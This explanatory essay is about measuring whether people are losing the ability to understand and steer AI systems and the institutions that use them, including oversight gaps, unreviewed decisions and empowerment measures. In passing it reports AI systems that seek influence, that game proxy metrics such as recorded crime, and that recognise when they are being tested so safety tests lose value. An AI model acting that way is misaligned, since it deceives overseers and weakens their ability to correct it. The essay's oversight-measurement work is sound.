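# Measuring whether humans are losing understanding of an AI-run world

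## Why people want to measure this

Companies, public agencies and research laboratories are giving artificial intelligence (AI) systems work that people used to do. A system may rank job applicants, flag a benefit claim for investigation, or write the software that another AI system will run on. Some researchers worry that people will gradually lose comprehension of these systems and the institutions that use them, and the ability to steer them. Comprehension means being able to explain what a system or institution does and why, notice when it goes wrong, and say what would change it. Steering means being able to make it behave differently, in the way intended. There is no generally accepted measure of this loss, but measuring it requires tracking things that can be counted or tested over time, such as the share of decisions that nobody checks or a manager's score on a test about the system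 they run.

Even before today's AI systems existed, people wanted a way to measure whether humans were losing understanding of an AI-run world, and much of that interest comes from an argument about measurement itself.

### Getting what can be measured

In a short essay, *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the training of models on human feedback, described two ways things could go wrong with AI. One is an abrupt breakdown caused by AI systems that seek influence for themselves. The other, described in Part I, is slow and could happen without any AI system seeking influence.

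Christiano distinguishes tasks that can be done by trial and error from tasks that require understanding. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, without knowing why they work. Helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no quick count shows whether the help succeeded. The helper has to understand what they are doing and why it would lead to a good outcome. Christiano's other examples are reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, raising someone's reported life satisfaction versus helping them live a good life, and increasing wealth on paper versus increasing real control over resources.

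Machine learning helps most with goals that can be measured, because it searches through an enormous number of possible strategies and keeps whatever scores well. Institutions already tend to favor measurable goals, and Christiano expects the technology to amplify that tendency. People talking about the future they want have so far had a strong influence on where society goes, but their influence would weaken relative to that of reasoning developed through trial and error.

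People will try to harness the new power with proxies, which are easy to count and stand in for things that are hard to observe. Profit stands in for value to consumers, and a low number of complaints stands in for good policing. A proxy works tolerably well as long as the easiest way to improve it is to improve the thing it stands for, but a strong enough search will find other ways. In Christiano's account, companies end up manipulating their customers and capturing their regulators, police forces suppress complaints and hide their failures, and investors are surrounded by advisers who persuade them that their money is having an effect.

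In Christiano's account, people notice such problems for a while and fix them, for example with a better proxy or a ban. As the whole system becomes more complicated, fixing it gets too hard for human reasoning, so people hand that over to trial and error as well, again with some measurable objective, and the same kind of problem recurs. Christiano does not expect a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone badly wrong. Many people would have a vague sense that something was wrong. Others could point out, correctly, that people were getting richer and that what was happening did not look so different from ordinary corporate lobbying.

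The essay is informal and contains no data. Its early steps are fairly easy to accept, since anyone who has worked under a target has seen a proxy diverge from its purpose. The claim that people will eventually lose the ability to correct bad proxies is more contestable. Auditors, courts, journalists and voters repair them all the time, and Christiano gives no date or level of complexity at which they would stop being able to. One could in principle check whether they still can, which is a large part of the case for measuring comprehension.

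### Why ordinary indicators are not enough

If the argument is even partly right, the statistics that governments already collect are poorly suited to detecting the problem. Recorded crime, for example, is the number of crimes multiplied by the share that victims report. A town with 1,000 crimes, half of them reported, records 500. If that figure drops to 400, there may have been 800 crimes with half reported, 1,000 with 40 percent reported, or 1,250 with 32 percent reported. In the last case, crime rose by a quarter while recorded crime fell by a fifth. An AI system whose owners reward it for lowering recorded crime would get the same reward in all three cases.

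Complaints against the police may fall because officers behave better or because the complaints form has become harder to find. Someone who sees only the total can't tell which happened without knowing how the police force works. The indicator can therefore improve while people's understanding declines, and without that understanding they can't tell that the improvement isn't real. Similarly, a rising stock portfolio doesn't show whether its owner could still direct what the companies in it do.

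Evidence from outside the process being optimised would help, such as a survey of crime victims or a direct test of what the responsible officials know. But a test score is also a proxy, and organisations can learn to optimise for it.

### Institutions that need people

In his essay, Christiano assumes that institutions roughly serve people now. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) examines why they do. Its title has become a name for the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. The paper identifies two mechanisms that keep institutions in line with what people want. People deliberately influence institutions by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human labour and thought, so they stop working if they stray too far from human needs.

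The American economy depends on people as both consumers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output, and labour's share has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. A person can reliably buy a cup of coffee because a long chain of other people find it worth their while to supply it, and the buyer has money mostly because they can do useful work. If AI systems do the work, money by default stops flowing mainly to workers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens are represented. Companies that insist on strict human oversight fall behind companies that do not.

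One of their mechanisms affects comprehension in particular, because firms and individuals stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to take it over. This may happen well before the machines can do the work, and fewer people would then be able to check it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that laws and elections might not protect people who had lost their wages, because these defences depend on one another. Economic power brings influence over policy and public opinion, so the economic change that led people to seek the state's protection would also weaken their influence over the state. This is plausible, but it is an argument about mechanisms rather than an observation. The figures for spending and pay show that the economy depends on people today, but they cannot show what it would do without them.

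Kulveit and colleagues say the risk calls for estimating the degree of disempowerment, among other things, and give two reasons why this would be difficult. First, the restraint that comes from institutions needing people is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen it absent, so there is no baseline. Second, in the milder of their economic scenarios, people keep their wealth through shares or state payments and the economy thrives "by traditional metrics" while labour's share of income drifts towards zero, so output alone would not reveal the problem. Labour's share would fall, which makes it a better warning sign than output. But it measures dependence on people and is little guide to what they understand, since an economy could go on paying 60 percent of its income to people who approve decisions they cannot explain.

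### The warnings of 2026

In a June 2026 editorial in *Science*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne warned of dependence on "systems that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide" (quoted in Pettersen, 2026, *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*). *《科学》：AI对人类的理解已开始超越人类对AI的理解*, a Chinese press report by 刘 (2026), describes the three trends behind the warning. AI systems increasingly design and optimise other AI systems in ways that people find hard to follow. They also interact in large groups, where their exchanges may drift away from human language and habits of reasoning. Meanwhile, they learn so much about human behaviour that AI comes to model people better than people understand AI. Horvitz and West add that, besides monitoring what the systems do, people need to see how the systems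 reshape human goals and judgements, and to keep both the ability and the will to question the systems.

The editorial was a warning from informed people, without measurements. The companies that build the models made more concrete statements the same year, about computer code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects company statements that AI already writes at least 75 percent of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, had written no code for more than two months. This alone need not reduce anyone's understanding, because people can still read code they didn't write.

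Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI for almost five years, wrote in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", a line that Bodkin and colleagues quote. He also wrote that researchers are becoming less able, and less willing, to "take true ownership" of work that models drive, and that colleagues in every part of the work rely on models even to perceive what is going on. Most of the statement is about a different danger, that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so tests of their good behaviour lose their value.

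In January 2026, an OpenAI researcher who posts under the name roon predicted that developers would openly admit they no longer fully understood the code they were submitting, and that the resulting failures would be harder to track down but fixable in the end (The Decoder, *OpenAI developer predicts programmers will soon "declare bankruptcy" on understanding their own AI-generated code*). Later that year, roon described having no real choice but to ask one copy of OpenAI's model Astra to read the output of another, and thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an Anthropic employee who said "there are days where everything breaks and I don't understand why".

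This evidence is limited because it comes from a handful of people at two companies describing their own habits, and they were not chosen as a sample. Reading code is also an imperfect sign of understanding it. Decades ago, programmers stopped reading the machine code that their compilers produce, and few of them regret it, although a compiler follows a published specification and a language model working from a loosely worded request does not. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a calmer account, in which people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Both accounts can be true, since a person may make every large decision without having read any of the underlying material. Whether such a decision amounts to steering depends on what that person could explain if asked.

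People want tests because asking more people what they think would not settle whether humans are losing understanding of an AI-run world. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett argue that AI tools can leave scientists believing they understand more about the world than they do. People under that illusion would sincerely report no problem.

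### A model's insides and the world outside

People discussing this often mix up how a model works inside with how a world that relies on such models works. Horvitz and West's list includes both kinds of puzzle, such as machine-designed AI, which is mainly about the insides of models, and large groups of interacting systems, which is about the world those systems make up.

Someone can understand a model's inner workings without understanding its role in the world, or the other way round. Engineers who could trace every calculation inside a credit-scoring model might still not know that a letting agency and a debt collector also use its scores, or that the collector's software reacts to the lender's in a way that pushes certain borrowers into default. A hospital manager might know nothing about the inside of a model that ranks patients by urgency, but know which patients it ranks, how often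 it errs, who can overrule it and what happens when they do. That manager would understand a good deal in the sense that matters here, just as people have always run institutions without being able to inspect the inner workings of the other people in them.

Bodkin and colleagues make a similar distinction in the examinations they propose for AI developers. They would expect a team to explain the design and behaviour of what it built, but not the root causes of a model's behaviour, which the whole field understands poorly. They also think AI will produce more output than people can review long before any single piece is too hard for an expert to understand.

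Most people already do not understand much of the world around them, but some human usually understands each part of it and makes the decisions. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano expects a world in which there may be no such person. He says he could not explain what goes on in an Amazon warehouse, and he does not think it inherently bad to live among things one does not understand, or even things that only AI systems understand. But people would then choose AI systems by their results, because they could not judge the reasoning, and would rely on other AI systems to catch bad behaviour. Christiano thinks this could turn out well, but it would require trust on behalf of all humanity. The average citizen's ignorance is therefore a poor indicator of lost understanding, because it has always been high. It matters more whether anyone can explain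 a given system or institution, and whether others can find that person.

### Two older ideas about people and machines

Well before modern AI, research on aircraft cockpits and industrial plants gave reasons to doubt that keeping a person in charge of each automated process is a simple remedy for loss of understanding.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People either act on a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Even a reviewer who knows enough to catch an error may not look for one, so a signature on a decision is weak evidence that anyone examined it. The strength of the bias also varies. In experiments from 1996 that Bodkin and colleagues cite, Kathleen Mosier and others found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less. A figure from one workplace may therefore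 be a poor guide to another where the incentives differ.

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, points out that designers automate a plant because they regard its operators as unreliable, then leave those same operators the tasks the designers could not automate: watching the machinery and taking over when it fails. People watch badly when almost nothing happens, and they take over badly when they have had no practice, because skill fades with disuse. If the computer has the job because it decides better or faster than a person, the person also has no sound basis for judging whether its decisions are correct. Bainbridge noticed too that the first supervisors of an automated plant were often its former manual operators, who drew on knowledge their successors would never have the chance to acquire. An organisation that automates today may therefore score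 well on comprehension for years, until the people who once did the work by hand retire, and if its machinery rarely fails, it will have few chances to notice the loss.

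## Deciding what counts as losing understanding

An organisation that wants to notice this loss before its veterans retire first has to decide whom to test, what to ask them and how much detail to expect. Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to flag claims for fraud investigation. A claimant wants to know why the system flagged her. Her caseworker needs to recognise when a flag is wrong, and the head of the fraud unit needs to know which kinds of claim the system gets wrong and what would happen if she made it stricter. A legislator who oversees the agency may only need to know who chose the system and why. Any one of these people could be well informed while the others are not, so an average of their scores would be of little use.

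They also need to understand different things. The caseworker can check fifty flags a week against their files, and be satisfied with each one, without noticing that most of the flags are for seasonal workers. If she noticed, she would learn something about the system, but she still would not know why the agency, as an institution, has kept it despite complaints.

The right level of detail is harder to choose. "It flags unusual claims" is true but too vague for the head of the unit to act on, and a complete list of the numbers inside the model would be no more useful to her. A workable rule is to include the details that would change what she does in her job.

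### Using AI and losing influence

AI use is the easiest thing to count, but it does not by itself show whether people are losing understanding. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, argues that many proposals for tracking gradual disempowerment do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. People who have AI write all their code have not necessarily lost anything important, and many will be glad of the help. The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews and other studies of the people concerned.

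*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about delegation. People who hand over decisions may still have the right to overrule them, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An agency whose system handles 95 percent of claims, and whose staff can explain, override and replace it, is in a better position than one whose system handles 20 percent but is understood by nobody. Ranking the two agencies by adoption alone would put them in the wrong order.

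A person can lose a skill without losing understanding. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The paper counts a lost skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. It doesn't count deferring to someone else as disempowering in itself, since children defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to defer.

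Sharma and colleagues applied this definition to 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, which they found in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations, so they couldn't see what users did afterward and could mostly rate only the potential for harm. Their study concerns what happens to individual users on a particular occasion. Someone with all their skills intact can still be disempowered in this sense, for example by sending an AI-drafted public comment that misstates their view. Assessing whether the people responsible for a system can still oversee it requires a separate definition, based on what those people are able to do.

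### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a definition of losing understanding that starts from a person whose results improve with AI while their grasp of the work declines. They call the divergence between assisted performance and retained understanding the Capability–Comprehension Gap.

They trace the gap to the steps that AI removes. An expert working alone has to decide which assumptions matter, look for missing evidence and think through how a solution could fail. When an AI system delivers a finished result, the expert only checks whether it looks plausible, and tends to stop once it does. The results are usually good, so nobody notices that the expert's understanding is fading. More accurate AI doesn't solve this because, as in an automated plant, the loss is harder to notice when failures are rare.

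Lin and colleagues then define a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum understanding that someone in a given role must retain for their oversight to be meaningful. Below it, the person can still approve or reject what the system produces but has no sound basis for doing either, a condition they call empty oversight. The minimum consists of three abilities:

- **Verification** means finding unsupported steps and contradictions in an output, however fluent it is.
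- **Reconstruction** means rebuilding the reasoning, including its assumptions and trade-offs, under time pressure and without an AI summary.
- **Boundary awareness** means recognising when evidence is missing or the risk is too high, so that the work should stop or go to someone else.

Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. The head of a fraud unit falls below the minimum if they could reconstruct the logic behind any flag but would never recognise when to suspend the system.

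Lin and colleagues are concerned with what people could do themselves if they had to. This is easy to confuse with automation bias, which is about how people behave when given a recommendation. A caseworker who conscientiously checks every flag may still lose the ability to work through a case herself after several years of ready-made flags. Another may accept flags without checking them on a busy afternoon, even though she could analyze any of them.

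Complacency, another long-studied problem, means watching a machine less closely because it usually works. Paying attention is not enough to meet the minimum, since an alert operator may see at once that something is wrong without knowing which assumption failed. Deskilling usually means losing the ability to do the work by hand, and Lin and colleagues don't ask people to keep all of that ability. A software developer may forget a language's exact syntax but must be able to reason about how a program can fail and which conditions must always hold inside it. A doctor need not diagnose every patient without AI but must be able to list possible diagnoses, spot contradictions and know when to escalate.

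The distinctions matter because organisations usually respond to automation bias with warnings, to complacency with alerts and to deskilling with manual practice. Lin and colleagues think all of these remedies fall short unless they also preserve the abilities needed for oversight.

Their paper makes an argument but reports no experiment that locates the threshold in any occupation. Its boldest claim is that oversight often collapses abruptly once understanding falls too far. That may be right, but a gradual decline would look equally sudden if nobody tested for it until something broke. A minimum is useful either way, because an organisation can set one without knowing whether oversight would collapse abruptly below it. Lin and colleagues leave the minimum to each field, which would have to specify what people must still understand, how to check it without AI help, and what failure would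 look like. Where nobody can meet the minimum, they say the organisation should redesign the system, change the human role or move responsibility to someone who can exercise it.

### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

The weakness of a fixed minimum is that a team's understanding can stay the same while the work becomes faster, riskier or harder to follow. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in its framework for companies that use AI to do AI research. It says that people have oversight of the research to the extent that they both understand it and exercise informed control over it to get the outputs they want.

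They want to track the oversight gap, which is the oversight a process needs minus the oversight it gets. They distinguish both quantities from *capacity*, the oversight an organisation could achieve with its expertise, staff and tools. An organisation may leave capacity unused because oversight costs money or because people are careless.

An invented example shows why the separation matters. Suppose 100 AI-written changes a week need careful review, and a team with the capacity to review 120 actually reviews 80, leaving a gap of 20. A year later, automation has raised the number that need review to 300. Better tools have raised the team's capacity to 320, but it is rushing to finish a new model and reviews only 200. The team now reviews two and a half times as many changes as before, but the gap has grown from 20 to 100. A manager who looked only at completed reviews, or only at capacity,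 would think things had improved.

Automation can narrow the gap in several ways. It can free researchers from routine coding and give them time to check results. AI systems leave extensive logs and written reasoning, which can make their work easier to audit than a person's, and a company can monitor them continuously, which would be unacceptable for employees. AI tools may do some of the checking better or more cheaply than people can. More capable systems may also make fewer mistakes and so need less oversight. Chan and colleagues add that researchers may spend the time they save on making models more capable, which could increase the need for oversight again.

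On the other hand, automated research may produce results that people struggle to follow, for instance if they rest on new mathematics. A company may employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the close knowledge of the code they need to spot errors. Time pressure also makes people careless. AI systems can run more experiments and write more code than people did, sometimes with more errors. If progress speeds up, each decision to build the next model may matter more. With very few people involved, society also has fewer independent checks on what a company does.

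Chan and colleagues propose metrics, such as how researchers divide their time, that others can use to find out which of these effects will be larger. They don't predict the answer themselves. They focus on changes in the need for oversight and don't say how much oversight is enough, because people weigh safety against cost and speed differently.

That is prudent, but it limits what a measurement can show. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar gap, between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them, and note that neither has an agreed scale. They add that control may still be adequate as the gap widens, because the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary, and that a constant gap may have been unsafe from the start. A trend in the oversight gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but deciding whether the remaining oversight is adequate still requires something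 like Lin and colleagues' minimum.

### Measuring steering in bits

Control can be given a number more directly. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain a measure that comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication. It treats a person's actions as messages sent to the world. Empowerment in this technical sense is the largest amount of information that the person's actions could carry to what the person later observes:

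empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

Here A is the action, S is the later observation and H is uncertainty in bits. H(S|A) is the uncertainty about the observation that remains once the action is known, and the maximum is over every way of choosing actions. If each action has only one possible result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the person can tell apart.

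Suppose the head of the fraud unit can give her system four orders: be stricter, be looser, pause, or send every flag to a person. If each order leads to a different result, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of influence. If "stricter" and "looser" lead to one result and the other two orders lead to another, she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit, though her control panel would look the same.

Extra orders don't increase empowerment unless they have new effects. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) considers an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. Its empowerment is 1 bit, the same as if it had only two actions with different effects. If the agent picked among the 100 at random, its choices would carry less than a tenth of a bit, because it would hardly ever pick the one with a different effect. Empowerment is higher because it measures what the agent *could* do, whether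 or not it does, so a manager who never intervenes can still have a lot of it.

This calculation already accounts for knowledge in one way. Suppose the software has two equally likely versions, and the effects of "stricter" and "looser" are swapped in one of them. If the head of the unit knows which version is running, she has 1 bit of influence over strictness. If she doesn't know, each order is equally likely to have either effect, so she has 0 bits. Salge and colleagues state the general rule that not knowing the state of the world can lower empowerment but never raise it.

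The forum post on measuring disempowerment describes a harder case, in which an AI system hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining what the buttons do. That person is not especially empowered. But if the remote has four buttons and each reliably produces a different result, the formula still gives 2 bits, because it does not account for whether the person knows which button does what.

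Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by the goals they could attain. For each goal the person might have, they consider how likely the person would be to achieve it if they tried, given what they know and how people actually behave. They raise each probability to a fixed exponent, add up the results and take the base-2 logarithm. Someone who can attain any of *k* goals with certainty has log₂ *k* bits of power, so a person with a labelled four-button remote has 2 bits. If the buttons are unlabelled and the person can press only one, the chance of getting any particular result is 1 in 4. With an exponent of 1, the simplest version of the formula, the four chances add up to 1 and the person has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham favour an exponent of 2, which gives more weight to reliable options and would put the unlabelled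 remote below 0 bits.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that the two measures can disagree by any amount. In one of their examples, a person has four possible goals and three moves. One version of the machine lets the person flip any of seven switches, none of which is related to the goals. Counting doing nothing, the person has eight options at each move, which gives 9 bits of influence. Another version freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the four goals, which gives about 3.7 bits. An AI assistant designed to maximise its user's influence would choose the first version, in which the user can't reach any of their goals.

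In another example, a person uses a machine to pursue either of two goals and succeeds 90 percent of the time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues then swap the machine's responses, so that trying for one goal produces the other. The success rate falls to zero, although an observer could still infer just as much from the results about which goal the person was pursuing. If the person learned of the swap, they could adjust and get back to 90 percent. The whole improvement would come from comprehension, because the machine would not have changed.

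Goal-based power is therefore closer to what steering means, but it is harder to measure. The result depends on which goals are on the list and on a model of how people behave, and the proofs concern small artificial worlds. For real systems, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest comparing how often people get what they want with how often they would get it by chance. A company could estimate this from its logs if it knew what each person had wanted. They advise against rewarding an AI system for scoring well, because that would corrupt the measure.

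It also matters whose steering one measures. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes how an AI assistant can reduce a bystander's influence even if every outcome remains possible, because other agents now bring those outcomes about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 percent of computer-generated environments. A new system could likewise give the head of the fraud unit more control and claimants less.

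### When ignorance of detail is harmless

One could object that none of this is new. Nobody has ever understood a whole economy, and companies broke laws and governments ignored majorities long before language models existed. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, an essay by a writer who worries about AI, describes how people already lose influence without it: competition can trap everyone in behaviour that none of them would choose, standard procedures leave little room for judgement, and central authorities take decisions away from the people they affect.

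This is another reason not to use the public's ignorance as an indicator, but it is a weaker objection to measuring change in what the people responsible for particular systems understand. If three people at the benefits agency can explain how its flags arise this year and nobody can in three years' time, understanding has been lost, however little the public knew. To detect that loss, the agency would need a record from before the change, which many organisations don't have.

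A comparison over time also misses cases where people never understood enough. A department that never understood its old payment software loses no understanding when it replaces that software with AI, but it may be unable to oversee either one. An organisation can also lose some understanding and still have enough, so losing understanding and having too little of it are separate findings.

Different people understand different parts of an economy, and Lin and colleagues likewise want researchers to treat an organisation's understanding as spread across its roles, documents and routines. A test of one manager could miss what her colleagues know. But this knowledge helps only if people can combine it in time, which is harder when an organisation stops recording the reasons for its decisions.

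The programmers who stopped reading machine code are a more encouraging precedent. Chan and colleagues make a similar comparison. They say that higher-level languages let developers write more complicated software than they could in assembly language, and that this software still behaves roughly as intended, although rare compiler bugs can cause subtle problems.

Not understanding the lower level does little harm here because the translation is dependable, many errors cause crashes or failed tests that the programmer can see, and specialists can still investigate the rest. With AI, too, a person can safely ignore a detail if knowing it would not change their decisions, or if a fault in it would show up in something they understand in time for someone to fix it.

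The head of the fraud unit can therefore ignore the numbers inside her model, but she needs to know if the system treats an unanswered letter as a sign of fraud. That error would lead to investigations of claimants who had only moved house, and nothing on her screen would warn her, because the investigations would look normal. A detail that is safe to ignore while a specialist is available may also stop being safe to ignore when the specialist leaves.

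### Whether understanding with AI help counts

Suppose the head of the unit can explain her system well with an AI assistant, but hardly at all without it. Lin and colleagues would say that she does not understand it well enough. They want independent checks to find out whether she could still reason about the system if the assistant were unavailable, slow or itself in dispute. They do not object to her using the assistant in her daily work.

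Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, gives a philosophical version of this position. A person can hold a belief because it came from a source that is usually right, or because they grasp the reasons for it. Hila argues that only grasping the reasons produces knowledge, but that a community needs both because nobody can check everything. Language models offer reliable answers without requiring people to grasp the reasons, so those who settle for correct answers have less incentive to understand them. If enough people do this, fewer can vouch for what the rest believe.

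Hila also held that language models only pass on information whose basis has already been established. That claim has held up poorly, as the paper by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues illustrates. According to its statement on AI use, one author developed the questions and candidate results in a long exchange with Claude, deciding which lines to pursue. Claude then drafted the text, did the mathematical derivations and wrote the code. The author steered the revisions and rewrote the prose for readability, while fresh copies of Claude and Google's Gemini checked for mistakes. The authors take full responsibility for the result.

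The author evidently understood enough to choose among the results and direct the work. He may also be able to prove the main theorem at a blackboard, but readers can't tell from the statement, and by Lin and colleagues' standard one would have to ask him. Until recently, a name on a mathematics paper was decent evidence of that ability.

There is a reasonable case for counting assisted understanding. People have always relied on notes, instruments and colleagues, so a test that takes away their normal tools is artificial. Chan and colleagues include AI oversight tools among the things that could narrow the oversight gap, and a test without such tools would understate what a team can do.

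The case for counting understanding that relies on AI help is weakest where oversight matters most. If the head of the unit suspects that the system is wrong, an explanation from the same model, or from another with the same faults, can't settle the matter. So the dispute is largely about whether the help would be available and trustworthy when something fails. Both sides would agree that people who learned from an AI system and can now explain the subject alone understand it.

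For everyone else, an organisation can record scores both with and without the assistant. The first measures how well people perform on ordinary days, and the second how well they perform when the assistant is unavailable or under suspicion. Two officials who both score 90 percent with help might score 85 and 40 percent without it, and only the one who scored 85 could be relied on to notice that the assistant had gone wrong.

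## Counting decisions that no person reviews

Both scores describe people who look at what a system does, but many decisions may never reach a person. The unreviewed share is the proportion of consequential decisions that take effect without a person examining them first. A decision is consequential if it materially affects someone's rights, money, health or safety, or commits an organisation to a course that is hard to reverse. An organisation can usually measure this share without testing anyone.

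### Making the count

The organisation starts by listing its decisions, including automated ones that are easy to miss. Suppose the benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a year. Its system flags 5,000 of them, and a caseworker reads every flagged file. The agency pays the other 95,000 without anyone looking at them. Each of those payments is also a decision, so the unreviewed share is 95 percent. If the agency listed only the flagged claims, it would report 0 percent. Recruiters can miss decisions in the same way if they read every application that a filter passes on but never see the rest. It is safer to build the list from outcomes, such as payments and refusals, than from the alerts a system raises.

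The organisation then has to say which decisions are consequential. Stopping a payment clearly counts, unlike choosing the layout of a letter. A hospital system that sorts a waiting list is harder to classify, since it doesn't refuse anyone, but patients at the bottom wait longer. The exact rule matters less than writing it down and keeping to it. Otherwise, the unreviewed share can fall just because someone has reclassified the awkward cases.

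Each kind of decision also needs a grade for human involvement:

- A person decides, perhaps using information from a system.
- The system proposes, and a person approves each case before it takes effect.
- The system decides, and a person handles the exceptions it passes on.
- No person takes part in individual cases.

Where a person decides or approves each case, every decision counts as reviewed. Where people handle exceptions, only the exceptions someone opened count as reviewed. Writing the rule a system applies does not count as reviewing the cases, but choosing the rule is itself a decision. When the head of a fraud unit makes her system stricter, she changes the outcome of thousands of claims, so that choice also belongs on the list of decisions.

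Counting unreviewed decisions depends on records of who opened each case and when. If an agency knows that 60 percent of its decisions went unreviewed and has no record for another 10 percent, it should report a range of 60 to 70 percent.

### Weighting by stakes

The unweighted share is the number of consequential decisions that no person reviews, divided by the total number of consequential decisions. Routine decisions far outnumber serious ones, so the share mostly reflects how often people review the routine ones.

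Suppose an agency renews 950,000 permits a year, 99 percent of them without review, and withdraws a benefit from 50,000 people, 10 percent of them without review. Then 940,500 + 5,000 = 945,500 of its million decisions are unreviewed, a plain share of 94.6 percent. The next year, 40 percent of withdrawals are unreviewed. Another 15,000 people lose a benefit without anyone reviewing their case, but the plain share rises only to 96.1 percent, a change that a minister could easily mistake for noise.

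A weighted share gives each decision a weight for what is at stake:

weighted share = total weight of unreviewed decisions ÷ total weight of all decisions

If a renewal has a weight of 1 and a withdrawal a weight of 100, the total weight is 950,000 + 5,000,000 = 5,950,000. The unreviewed part is 940,500 + 500,000 = 1,440,500 in the first year, or 24 percent of the total. In the second year it is 940,500 + 2,000,000 = 2,940,500, or 49 percent, about double the first year's share.

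The weight of 100 is a judgement, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Weight of a withdrawal | Share when 10% of withdrawals are unreviewed | Share when 40% are unreviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain share) | 94.6% | 96.1% |
| 10 | 68% | 79% |
| 100 | 24% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 41% |

The same agency in the same year could therefore report 68 percent or 12 percent. A weighted share means little on its own, and a comparison between two agencies that chose their own weights means even less. The direction of change is more reliable, since the share rises in every row.

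Whether the share rises or falls can also depend on the weight. Suppose the agency also hires people to check renewals in the second year, so that unreviewed renewals fall from 99 to 95 percent. There are now 38,000 fewer unreviewed renewals and 15,000 more unreviewed withdrawals. The plain share falls to about 92 percent, while the share with a weight of 100 still rises to 49 percent. The two changes cancel out at a weight of 38,000 ÷ 15,000, or about 2.5, so nobody needs to settle whether a withdrawal deserves a weight of 50 or 200. The agency can claim an improvement only if it thinks losing a benefit is less than about two and a half times as serious as having a permit renewed.

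The agency knows most about its decisions, but it also gains most from a low weight on the ones it has automated, and claimants would choose different weights. Weighting decisions by the money at stake is easy to check, but it gives the same weight to a sum that is a week's income for a poor family and a trivial amount for a large firm. A legislature or an outside auditor could set the weights after hearing from both sides, preferably before anyone has seen the year's figures. Whoever sets the weights, the agency should publish the counts for each kind of decision so that people who disagree with the official weights can apply their own.

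An AI system can also assign the weights. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude rate the risk of 998,481 actions that AI agents took through the company's public programming interface. A score of 1 meant that an action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. People could hardly score a million actions by hand, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the data. But a measure of human understanding that used such scores would depend on a model's ratings of what matters. If the scores were used directly as weights, the riskiest action would also count for at most ten times as much as the safest. In the table, a weight of 10 leaves the rise in unreviewed withdrawals looking fairly modest.

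### Bundling and splitting

An agency that can't change the weights can still change what it counts as one decision. Suppose a manager approves the 20,000 unreviewed withdrawals with 20 signatures, one for each batch of 1,000. If the agency then records all of them as reviewed, its weighted share of unreviewed decisions drops from 49 to 16 percent.

The weighted share also depends on how decisions are split. The agency might record each renewal as three automated decisions: confirming the applicant's identity, checking the fee and issuing the permit. If each step has a weight of 1, the share rises from 49 to 61 percent, although nothing has changed for anyone. An agency that wanted a lower figure could instead split up the work that people do review.

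Counting one outcome for one person as one decision removes most of this freedom. A batch signature would then count as review only for the cases that someone opened. Decisions that affect many people at once, such as the fraud unit's choice of a stricter setting, don't fit this rule well and probably need a separate list.

### When a low share is bad and a high one is fine

A caseworker who approves each withdrawal within seconds lowers the share of unreviewed decisions as much as one who reads the whole file. The share can therefore be low even when reviews are cursory, and only a separate check of whether reviewers catch errors would reveal this.

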